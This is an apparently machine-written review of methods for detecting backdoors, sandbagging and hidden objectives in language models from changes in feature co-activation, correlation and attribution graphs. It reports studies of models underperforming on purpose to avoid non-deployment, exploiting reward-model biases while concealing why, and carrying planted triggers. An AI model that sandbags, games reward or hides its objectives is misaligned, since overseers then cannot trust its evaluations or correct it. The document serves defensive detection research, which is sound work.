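# Detecting backdoors and hidden objectives from changes in how a model's internal features depend on each other

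## Backdoors, sandbagging, hidden objectives and how features depend on each other

Training can leave a language model with behaviour that never appears in ordinary use. Researchers look for this behaviour in the model's answers, in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Some who study activations examine which internal parts are active together, because they expect concealed behaviour to change that pattern.

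The simplest case is a *password-locked model*, which gives unremarkable answers until a password appears in the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made several in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. For one of them, they fine-tuned (further trained) Deepseek-7B-Coder, a capable programming model, on two kinds of examples. They paired ordinary prompts with poor code from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, and paired prompts that had a password before and after the question with good code. Someone who tests the resulting model without the password sees weak code and has little reason to suspect that the model can do much better.

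### Three kinds of concealed behaviour

A *backdoor*, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the *trigger*. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give an example with handwritten digits. They stamped a white mark on the corner of some pictures of a 9, labelled those pictures 0, and mixed them into the training set. The trained network still read an ordinary 9 as a 9 but read a 9 with the mark as a 0.

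*Sandbagging* is scoring below one's real ability on an evaluation. Researchers often imitate it in the laboratory with password locking, in which a model shows an ability only when given a password. The password works like a backdoor's trigger, except that it releases an ability evaluators want to see rather than conduct only an attacker wants. Evaluators can also use the password to prove that the model still has the ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) required their sandbagging models to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test.

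A model can sandbag without a password or any other fixed string. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was given the goal of advancing mathematical research and a notice that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model did worse than it did without the notice, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

A *hidden objective* is a goal that a model learned in training and does not disclose. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately created one. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the automatic graders that score a chatbot's answers during training, have 52 particular biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and never to admit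 why. The model also exploited biases outside the 47, which the researchers take as evidence that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

The model in the mathematics experiment only received instructions. The others are *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test whether detectors find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms covering 14 behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses, while others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may appear only in particular contexts.

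How a defender can detect a hidden behaviour depends on when it is active. A backdoor stays off unless the defender happens to find the trigger. A sandbagging model often underperforms during the test itself, and the defender has to work out whether it is hiding an ability or lacks it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a version of Google's Gemma-2 that answers multiple-choice questions competently with its trigger and at near-random accuracy without it. An evaluator would normally have to read many sampled answers to be sure that it was not simply a poor model. A hidden objective may affect nearly every input, which leaves the defender no obviously normal condition in the same model to compare with.

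### Features and co-activation

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations, and a *neuron* is one position in that list. Neurons are hard to study individually because they rarely match a concept that a person would recognise. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that approximates the list using a few *features* from a very large set. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature, which is zero for most of them. Its decoder multiplies each active feature's fixed direction by its strength and adds the results. Training rewards the SAE for matching the original activations and penalises it for using many features at once.

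The word *feature* can mean either a single neuron or a direction that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One of the features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Two features *co-activate* when both are active on the same input or token. The table gives invented data for four features on six inputs, in an original model and an altered copy (1 means active). Only feature B's activations differ between the two models.

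| Feature | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both models | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| B, original model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| B, altered model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| C, both models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| D, both models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 6 |

Anyone who monitors only how often each feature is active sees no change, because A is active on two inputs and B on three in both models. But in the original model, A and B are active together on one of the six inputs, exactly as chance would predict (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). In the altered model, B is active every time A is. Every other pair is active together as often as before. The whole subject is based on the idea that the relation between features can change while their individual rates stay the same. A model's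 *dependency structure* is the pattern of such relations, statistical or causal, over all its features.

Co-activation in real models is far from random. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) measured dependency between features in Gemma-2-2b, an ordinary model with no backdoor. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, counted two SAE features as occurring together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens, and grouped the features by co-occurrence. Features for code and mathematics formed their own group under every measure of co-occurrence they tried.

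Measuring how features depend on each other takes a lot of text. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counted how often pairs of features from neighbouring layers fired together. For one pair of layers, at least 96% of the feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, as did 86% in 10 million tokens. In a few hundred clean prompts, most pairs will fire together too rarely for a defender to measure their dependence.

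An SAE can also distort the dependencies between features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tests this on a toy problem with four known features. When the four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature fired only alongside a second, the SAE merged the second feature's direction into the first feature's latent, and the second feature's own latent stopped firing on those inputs. So an SAE can make two features appear never to fire together even when one always fires with the other.

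Geneticists have drawn the same distinction for years. *DGCA*, a software package for comparing gene correlations between conditions, separates changes in single genes from changes in pairs. The clean case in the table, where correlations change but averages stay steady, is uncommon in gene data. Farahbod and Pavlidis (2018), in *Differential coexpression in human tissues*, compared five tissues and found that average activity levels substantially explained up to 75% of the changes in gene correlations. At the extreme, a gene that is switched off cannot correlate with anything. Only 25% of the changes with steady averages reappeared in outside data, compared with 52% of all tissue-specific links. The proportions may differ in language models, but researchers who report changed dependencies should check whether the features' own rates also changed.

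### Why a trigger should tie features together

The hypothesis is that training a model to hold a backdoor, sandbag or pursue a concealed goal changes its dependency structure enough for a test to detect. Zheng and colleagues based their version on the neuroscience saying "Neurons that fire together wire together" and on the fact that a trojaned network must switch its prediction when the trigger is present. They reasoned that some neuron near the output must therefore depend strongly on some neuron near the input, and they reported such shortcuts in trojaned image networks.

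For language models, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that, whatever the planted output, the model must detect the trigger, carry a signal through the middle layers and redirect the output at the end. They traced these steps in Gaperon-8B, an English-French model whose developers planted a harmless trigger, three Latin words that make it continue an English text in French. They used activation patching, in which they replaced the trigger with noise, pasted in one component's activation from an intact run, and measured how much of the French came back. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, gather the trigger onto the last token in layers 3 to 7 of 32, with no single head contributing more than about 3% of the effect. A component in the final layer accounts for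 about 63% of the effect. Over a long stretch of layers in between, simple classifiers that recognise ordinary French classified the text as English, although the signal was present throughout.

Sandbagging models show a similar order of events. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, find that early layers encode the intention to underperform along one direction in the activations, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. Resetting that direction to its honest value at a single layer recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs. The same reset failed at every layer in models that had also been retrained with circuit breaking, which in these models spread the change across a band of layers.

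Neither study measured dependency between features. Patching measures how much the output depends on one component, and Tan and colleagues worked with a single direction. But both studies establish that an early-to-late link exists for a dependency method to find, at least in the models they analyzed.

The link may not look unusual, however. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares the ten attention heads that matter most for a Gaperon trigger with the ten that matter most for the same language in ordinary text. The heads common to both lists made up between 0.18 and 0.43 of all the heads on either, where chance would give less than 0.01. This is again a measure of overlap between components, not dependency. It suggests that the trigger reuses components the model already has, so a detector that looks for a strange new feature may miss it.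 A dependency method could detect the trigger if it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, as in the table, but reusing an existing route may also leave the combinations looking much as usual.

The parts may also be hard to pair up. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examined SAE features in the same family of models, individually and in sets. It found that many features that detect the trigger almost perfectly have little control over the French output, and removing them rarely stops it. The features whose removal does stop it are in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to.

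A bigger gap in the argument is that the feature that recognises the trigger should be inactive when the trigger is absent, so no signal would pass along the link. A defender with only clean inputs must rely on the link leaving a trace anyway, for instance because the feature responds weakly to things that resemble the trigger.

The argument is weaker still for hidden objectives, because there may be no fixed cue to recognise. The chocolate example still gives some reason for hope. Anthropic's researchers found features about reward-model biases active alongside features about cooking while the model wrote a recipe, and they showed that the bias features caused the model to add chocolate by switching them on and off. A dependency method would look for odd pairings like this one, although the researchers found it by inspecting features, not by computing dependencies.

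One study of sandbagging measured dependence directly, but between attention heads rather than features. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) recorded how strongly heads vary together over 400 exam questions, once with a prompt asking for correct answers and once with a prompt that rewarded wrong ones. They then sorted the heads into groups that vary together. Under sandbagging, the share of a head's possible links that go to its own group fell in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt changed this share by at most 0.24 points. Sandbagging therefore loosened the links slightly but consistently, whereas the argument from triggers would lead us to expect a tighter link somewhere.

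### Altered models and suspicious inputs

Niyigaba and colleagues changed only the prompt in that comparison, not the model's weights. Their result therefore bears on only one of the two questions a detector may try to answer, which is whether a given input is activating something concealed. Answering it requires a verdict on every prompt. The other question is whether somebody altered the model, which requires a single verdict per model, preferably before anyone deploys it. *STAR* (2026) points out that methods which examine a model for tampering do not apply to attacks that work through the prompt and leave the parameters intact.

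A defender's options depend on what they have access to. A method measures change against a *reference*, which is a set of trusted inputs or a trusted model, and some defenders have neither. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a person who has downloaded a model but can only send it prompts, with no training data and no original weights to compare. Dependency methods cannot be used in this setting because they need activations. Zheng and colleagues instead assume that the defender has the model itself and a few clean inputs.

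Defenders usually can't get a model's training data because organisations obtain models from vendors and public repositories and receive only the finished product, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, written after a multi-year US intelligence research programme. Some defenders do have example models labelled as clean or trojaned, which they can use to train a detector. In the programme, methods that examined weights worked best on smaller models and when these examples were available.

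A trusted earlier version of the same model is more useful for comparison, because any difference between the two, harmful or not, must come from the training in between. The evaluators in the exercise run by Taylor and colleagues had a weaker substitute, a less capable model they knew to be benign.

Defenses tend to make modest assumptions about the inputs available to the defender, who doesn't know the trigger in either of the following papers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the defender access to the model's internals and perhaps a small set of verified clean samples. In *SpecGuard* (2026), the defender has a little harmless traffic and a clean second model that drafts text for the suspect model to accept or reject. The method measures the acceptance rate, which depends on the model's outputs, and does not measure how its features depend on each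 other.

Detectors of both kinds usually produce a score, and two numbers describe how good that score is. The *AUROC*, or AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose two altered models score 9 and 6, and two clean ones score 7 and 2. The altered model scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of an altered model with a clean one, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Acting on a score requires a threshold, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of good cases that score above it.

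When bad cases are rare, a detector with a seemingly acceptable false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tests small add-ons that train a model to describe its own learned behaviours, so it studies verbal reports, not dependencies between features. Something like sandbagging was reported in 33.0% of responses from two sandbagging models and 15.8% of responses from comparable models that do not sandbag. If 1% of responses came from sandbagging models, 10,000 responses would include 33 correct reports and about 1,564 false ones.

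The usual control is a *benign fine-tune*, a model with similar extra training but without the harmful behaviour. Taylor and colleagues deliberately built harmless models that could have odd habits, such as switching languages or piling up double negatives, which do not affect test scores but can set off a detector that reacts to anything unusual.

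## How dependency structure is measured and a change tested

A defender who wants to know whether training changed the links between features needs a measure of each link's strength and a test that separates real changes from noise. Statisticians developed most of these tools to study links among genes and among brain regions. Applying them to language models is harder because an SAE has thousands of features, nearly all of which are inactive on any given token.

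### Correlation and co-occurrence

For two features that are either on or off, the *covariance* is the share of inputs on which both fire, minus the share that chance would produce if they were independent:

cov(A, B) = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

Its size depends on how often the features fire, so researchers usually divide it by both standard deviations. The result is the *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1:

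corr(A, B) = cov(A, B) / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))]

The Pearson correlation of activation strengths works the same way, but with averages instead of shares. It captures only linear relations. *Differential Network Analysis* (Shojaie, 2020) lists alternatives for other relations, such as rank correlation and mutual information.

Researchers who study SAE features often work from counts instead. Let n be the number of inputs, n_A and n_B the numbers on which A and B fire, and n_AB the number on which both fire. In the earlier invented example, A fires on two of six inputs and B on three. Both fire on one input in the original model and on two in the altered one.

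| Measure | Formula | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | n_AB / (n_A + n_B − n_AB) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Dice | 2n_AB / (n_A + n_B) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Overlap | n_AB / (smaller of n_A and n_B) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Simple matching | (inputs with both on or both off) / n | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Share of A's firings that include B | n_AB / n_A | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Phi | the correlation above, for on-off data | 0 | 0.71 |

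All six measures rise, but only phi is zero when the features coincide exactly as often as chance predicts. This matters when firing rates change too. Two independent features that each fire on 1% of inputs have a Jaccard score of about 0.005. If both start firing on 10%, the score rises to 0.053, although they are still independent. Simple matching gives a high score to independent features that rarely fire. Two that each fire on 1% of inputs agree on 98% of inputs, because both are usually off.

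Li and colleagues tried five of these measures on Gemma-2-2b, all except the share of A's firings. They compared the feature groups each measure produced with the same features' SAE decoder directions, and phi gave the closest match.

The share of A's firings that include B has a different use because it changes when A and B are swapped. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, computed it for SAEs trained on numerical summaries of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. They kept the strongest links that form no loops and pointed each one from the more common feature to the rarer one. This produced families in which a broad parent feature fires with several narrow children that rarely fire with each other. In their smallest astronomy SAE, a parent and child typically fired together about eleven times as often as two children did. Such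 families are ordinary structure, and a harmless change to one parent could alter its links to all its children at once.

The defender also has to choose the window of text within which features count as firing together. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) recorded which features fire in each sentence of a biology textbook, then merged sentences into paragraphs, subchapters and chapters and computed a Jaccard graph at each level. Two features that never fire in the same sentence may both fire in most chapters. A trigger's effect may last only a few tokens, and a wide window would mix it with unrelated firings.

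Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b are independent, while a small fraction form clusters that fire together more often than they would by chance. The clusters shrink as the SAE gets wider. Independence is therefore a fair starting assumption for most pairs of features, but a defender needs a reference for comparison, because flagging every dependent pair would mostly turn up normal clusters.

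### Direct and indirect links

Correlation cannot distinguish a direct link between two features from one that passes through a third. Shojaie gives an example with three normally distributed variables, in which variable 1 is directly linked to variables 2 and 3, with a correlation of 0.8 each. Variables 2 and 3 have no direct link, yet their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and collecting more data only makes the false link look more certain.

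*Partial correlation* removes the indirect part. To compute it, one predicts variable 2 from all the other variables except 3, predicts variable 3 from all the others except 2, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. In the example the result is zero. One can get every partial correlation at once by arranging all the covariances in a matrix Σ and inverting it. Statisticians call the inverse the *precision matrix*, Ω:

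partial corr(j, k) = −Ω_jk / √(Ω_jj × Ω_kk)

If the variables are jointly normal, a zero in Ω means that two variables are independent once all the others are known.

Suppose a backdoored model has a feature T that activates on the trigger and in turn activates two other features, A and B. The covariance matrix then shows three links: T–A, T–B and A–B. The precision matrix would ideally show only T–A and T–B, which describes the mechanism better. But a link in the precision matrix is direct only relative to the features that were measured. If the SAE has no feature for the trigger, the A–B link stays in the precision matrix too.

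Inverting Σ is impossible when there are more features than inputs, and unreliable when there are only slightly fewer. The usual remedy is the *graphical lasso*, which chooses the Ω that minimises

trace(SΩ) − log det Ω + λ × (sum of the absolute entries of Ω)

where S is the measured covariance matrix. The first two terms reward a good fit to the data. The last one penalises links, so weak ones drop to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them. The method still assumes normal data, and SAE activations, which are mostly zeros, are nothing like normal. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Covariate-Adjusted Inference for Differential Analysis of High-Dimensional Networks*, mention the Ising model as a standard choice for on-off variables. It gives each pair a coefficient that is zero when the pair has no direct link.

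### Co-activation graphs

A *co-activation graph* has one node per feature and an edge whose weight is the correlation between two features. Here is an invented one with four features:

| Pair | A–B | B–C | C–D | D–A | A–C | B–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) builds co-activation graphs from the neurons of networks that choose actions in simulated environments. It compares separate graphs for each labelled set of situations, such as critical and non-critical ones. These graphs measure dependency between features, but the networks had no backdoors.

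They summarised each graph in two ways. *Centrality* ranks nodes by importance. The simplest version adds up a node's edge weights, which gives A 1.0, B 1.1, C 1.0 and D 0.7. Gross and Spieker used PageRank, which also gives a node more credit when its neighbours are important:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ_j w_ij × PR(j)/s_j

N is the number of nodes, w_ij is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, s_j is the sum of j's edge weights, and d is usually 0.85. The computation repeats until the scores converge.

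*Communities* are groups of nodes with strong links inside the group and weak ones outside. The Louvain algorithm looks for the grouping with the highest modularity:

Q = Σ over groups of [weight inside the group / m − (sum of its nodes' edge weights / 2m)²]

where m is the total weight of all edges, here 1.9. Splitting the four features into {A, B} and {C, D} gives (0.6/1.9 − (2.1/3.8)²) + (0.4/1.9 − (1.7/3.8)²), or about 0.02. The best possible score is 1, so this graph has almost no community structure. Both formulas also assume positive weights, which means that a defender has to drop negative correlations or take their absolute values, and either choice throws information away.

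A cruder measure summarizes the whole dependency structure in one number. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) computes the *effective rank* of the co-activation matrix. This matrix is a Gram matrix, a kind of table that some backdoor detectors compute from raw activations. Its effective rank is high when features fire together in many different combinations and low when a few combinations recur. Adding one new link among millions would barely change the effective rank.

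Correlation graphs carry information about what a model is doing. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on graphs of correlations between neurons to recognise answers in which a model had hallucinated. In all three models tested, the classifiers beat a baseline that used only averaged word vectors of the question and answer. The comparison is weak because it doesn't show whether classifiers trained on the neurons' activations alone would have done as well.

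### Attribution graphs

Edges in a co-activation graph say nothing about cause. An *attribution graph* instead estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output on one particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define an edge from feature s to feature t as

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. If s has an activation of 2 and the connection has a weight of 0.5, s contributes 1 to t. A feature that is off contributes nothing.

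To find connections between features, they replace parts of the model with *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a component's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it is given. For their 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of sampled prompts. To study a given prompt, they add the remaining error back in so that the outputs match exactly. The replacement may still compute those outputs differently from the original, so they also push individual features up or down in the original model and check whether other features respond as the graph predicts. The responses broadly matched the predictions, with some deviations.

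The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they record what information moved from one token to another but not why. This is a serious gap for backdoors like the one in Gaperon-8B, where attention heads gather information about the trigger at the last token.

Correlation graphs and attribution graphs can disagree. If text about cells activates two features separately, they correlate even though neither affects the other. Measuring a correlation also takes many inputs, while an attribution graph can be built from one. Winnicki and colleagues built both kinds of graph from the same set of biology features in Gemma. Their Jaccard graph shows which features occur together, and their transcoder graph shows which features in layer 20 feed which features in layer 21 on a chosen sentence.

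The best evidence that the shape of attribution graphs is informative comes from a study of reasoning errors. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems step by step and labelled each step correct or incorrect. They fitted the model with transcoders, built an attribution graph for each step, and kept the nodes and edges that carried most of the influence on the output. They then computed statistics from each graph and trained a classifier on them to predict whether the step was correct.

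| Task | AUROC with graph statistics | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The other methods included simple classifiers on the model's average activations, which did little better than guessing. The graph statistics measure more than dependency. Some describe individual features, such as how strongly they fire and how much they influence the output. Others describe the graph's shape, meaning how dense and well connected it is and which nodes are central. Removing the shape statistics lowered the arithmetic score from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those for individual features lowered it to 0.883. The shape statistics, which capture dependency, therefore added a little, but most of the signal remained without them.

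The classifier also transferred badly between tasks. When trained on word problems and tested on logic, it scored 0.46, which is worse than guessing. A detector trained on one kind of backdoor may also transfer badly to another. Even with good AUROCs, the classifier raised many false alarms. To catch 95% of wrong steps, it had to flag 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in the word problems.

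In at least one case, the graph did lead to the cause of an error. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. The researchers traced the error to one strongly active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added first and got the right answer.

A follow-up, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), used graph statistics to predict how accurately a simple classifier can read a concept from a given layer. In layers where the classifier was more accurate, influence ran through fewer dominant nodes and the graph was denser. Features also fired more strongly in those layers, so this result again mixes dependency between features with the activity of individual features.

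Results on messier tasks are less encouraging. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed failures on ordinary benchmarks by tracing why a model ranked a wrong token above a right one. Its graphs connect whole activation vectors at each token and layer, so they do not measure links between features. The method was informative for only some failures, and the researchers could find a clean pair of wrong and right tokens in only 17% to 41% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

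Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied something closer to concealed behaviour in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They drew attribution graphs for deceptive answers from Qwen3-4B, used them to pick out features related to deception, and showed that turning these features up or down shifts the model between deceptive and honest answers. This establishes that these features affect deception, but not that the links between them differ from those in an ordinary model.

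### Testing whether two structures differ

The basic question is whether two models, or two sets of inputs, have equal covariance matrices. The covariance matrices are equal exactly when the precision matrices are equal, but the tests differ because a change spreads over different entries in each matrix.

Sum-type tests add up the squared differences over all pairs. Maximum-type tests use only the largest difference, after dividing each one by its expected noise. Suppose there are a million pairs whose standardised differences are independent and pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1. The squares then add up to about 1,000,000, give or take 1,400, and the largest difference is about 5.

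- One pair changes by 8. The sum rises by about 64, which is invisible. The maximum jumps from 5 to about 8, which chance would almost never produce.
- Every pair changes by 0.1. The sum rises by 10,000, about seven standard deviations. The maximum hardly moves.

A maximum-type test suits a backdoor that ties a few features tightly together, while a sum-type test seems better suited to the slight loosening that Niyigaba and colleagues measured across attention heads under sandbagging. A defender seldom knows which kind of change to expect, so *High-dimensional Two-sample Precision Matrices Test* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2018) combines several tests. Each takes the s largest standardised differences, raises them to a power p, adds them and takes the p-th root. With p = 2 the result behaves like a sum-type test, and as p grows it approaches the maximum.

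Entries that share a feature are correlated, which makes it difficult to work out how large such a statistic can get by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimate this by simulation. They multiply each input's contribution by a random number drawn from a normal distribution, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. If the real statistic exceeds nearly all the simulated ones, they conclude that the matrices differ.

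A positive test shows only that something changed, so a *differential network* is used to show which edges differ. Shojaie warns against estimating a network for each condition and marking the edges present in only one. An edge may be missing from a network merely because there was too little data to detect it. A better approach is to estimate the difference Ω₂ − Ω₁ directly, assuming only that it has few non-zero entries. This should suit a fine-tuned model and its original, which presumably share most of their structure, however complicated that structure is.

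Even a correct differential network can be misleading. *Network Differential Connectivity Analysis*, by Zhao, Ottinger and colleagues (2019), describes three variables that are all directly linked. In a second population, variable 3 loses both of its links, while the relation between variables 1 and 2 stays the same, with a covariance of −0.5 in both populations. But the precision matrix entry for 1 and 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because variable 3 no longer carries any information about them. A test that compares precision entries would therefore report a change between 1 and 2. In at least 92% of runs in the paper's simulations, one such test wrongly flagged nodes whose neighbours had not changed.

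This error may be tolerable when detecting tampering, since something nearby did change, but it makes the mechanism harder to find. The alternative method first estimates which neighbours a node has in both networks, then checks whether the node has any other neighbour in either one. It detects links that appear or disappear, but not links that only change in strength.

### Adjusting for topic

Two sets of inputs can give different dependency structures even when the model is the same. Suppose a link has a strength of 0.6 on code and 0.2 on prose. Its average strength is 0.4 if half the inputs are code, but 0.24 if only a tenth are. A test that ignores topic would report a change in the model when only the mix of inputs differs.

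Mixing topics can also hide a real change. If two features have no link in the original model, but a link of +0.3 on code and −0.3 on prose in the altered one, an equal mix of both averages to zero, matching the original. Measuring each topic separately reveals the change.

Hudson and Shojaie handle both cases by treating the strength of each link as a function of the covariate, such as a patient's age or sex, or a prompt's topic or length. Their test checks whether this function is the same in both groups, so it compares the groups at the same covariate values, while the usual test compares only average strengths. In simulations, their test produced fewer false positives than tests that don't adjust for the covariate, and in some settings it also found more real differences.

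Running identical inputs through two models removes the first problem but not the second. Comparing suspicious prompts with normal ones in a single model removes neither, because the prompts may differ in topic, length and language as well as in whether they contain a trigger.

### Persistent homology

All the graph summaries so far depend on the threshold above which a correlation counts as an edge. A defender who keeps only correlations above 0.5 may get a different answer from one who keeps those above 0.3. *Persistent homology* avoids choosing one threshold by going through them all and recording when clusters and loops appear and disappear.

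The method first turns each correlation into a distance, 1 − correlation, so that strongly correlated features are close together. The four features above have distances of 0.4 (A–B), 0.5 (B–C), 0.6 (C–D), 0.7 (D–A), 0.9 (A–C) and 1.0 (B–D). The method then raises a threshold from zero and connects two features once the threshold reaches their distance. Whenever three features are all connected to each other, it fills in the triangle.

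| Threshold | What happens | Clusters | Open loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each feature is alone | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | A joins B | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | C joins them | 2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | D joins them | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | D connects to A and closes the ring A–B–C–D | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | A connects to C; triangles ABC and ACD fill the ring | 1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | B connects to D; nothing new appears | 1 | 0 |

The output is a list of lifetimes. Three clusters end at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 by merging into others, and one never ends. One loop lasts from 0.7 to 0.9. Long lifetimes usually indicate robust structure, and short ones are often noise.

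Now suppose that training ties A to C, raising their correlation from 0.1 to 0.35 and cutting their distance to 0.65. Triangle ABC fills at 0.65. When D connects to A at 0.7, triangle ACD fills immediately, so no open loop appears. The clusters still merge exactly as before, so someone who only counts clusters would miss this shortcut across the ring.

The lifetimes do not identify individual features, so they can be used to compare networks whose neurons do not correspond to each other, as Zheng and colleagues did with clean and trojaned image networks. For the same reason, two quite different graphs can have the same lifetimes.

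### How much data a rare trigger needs

A simple model shows what a dependency test can gain and what it costs. Two features fire independently, each on a share p of inputs. A trigger appears on a share e of inputs and fires both. The features then coincide on a share e + (1 − e)p² of inputs, and each one fires on a share e + (1 − e)p. Subtracting the square of the second share from the first gives

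cov(A, B) = e(1 − e)(1 − p)²

With p = 0.01 and e = 0.001, the covariance is about 0.00098. Each feature fires on 1.099% of inputs and has a variance of about 0.0109, so the correlation is about 0.09.

The change in the individual features is even smaller than the change in their dependence. On 15,000 inputs, each feature would fire about 165 times, compared with 150 without the trigger. Random variation alone is about 12, so nobody would notice the increase. The two features would fire together about 16 times, compared with about 1.8 times for independent features with the same rates.

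An SAE with 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs (16,000 × 15,999 / 2). To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, a defender can divide 0.05 by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction), which gives a threshold of about 4 in 10 billion for each pair. If 1.8 joint firings are expected, the chance of 16 or more is about 1 in 10 billion, so 16 is enough to flag a pair, but 15 is not. With 15,000 inputs, the defender has a slightly better than even chance of finding the pair, and with 25,000 the chance exceeds 90%.

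The required sample size should be calculated from exact count probabilities. The usual formula for testing a correlation assumes a bell curve and gives about 4,700 inputs, which is too few. With that many inputs, the pair would be active together about 5 times, against 0.6 expected if the features were independent. Independent features reach 5 about once in 3,200 pairs, so among 128 million pairs, roughly 40,000 independent ones would look just as suspicious.

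The calculation also assumes that unaffected features are independent, but some normally fire together. A careful defender would instead count joint firings in a reference model, and that second count adds noise. With 42,000 inputs through each model, the pair would fire together about 46 times in the altered model and 4 times in the reference. If the two models had equal rates, 50 joint firings would split at least this unevenly in that direction about twice in 10 billion cases, which is rare enough to pass the test. The comparison therefore needs almost three times as many inputs as the calculation that assumes independence.

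The test also has to be a maximum-type test, one based on the largest single difference, because at 15,000 inputs this one pair would add about 120 to a sum of squared differences that fluctuates by 16,000 or more.

With only clean inputs, e and the covariance are both 0, however many inputs the defender has, unless the dormant mechanism also alters normal processing. If ordinary phrases resembling the trigger fire both features on one clean input in 10,000, the same formula applies with e = 0.0001. The defender then needs about 530,000 inputs for even odds of detection, because the signal is ten times weaker and the background of chance firings is the same.

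### Dependencies that pairs cannot show

Suppose features A and B each fire on half of all inputs, independently, and a third feature C fires when exactly one of them does. C is then the *exclusive or* (XOR) of A and B.

| A | B | C = A XOR B | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

A and C are both on in one row out of four, as expected if they were independent (1/2 × 1/2). The same is true of A and B, and of B and C. Every pair is therefore independent, but any two of the features determine the third.

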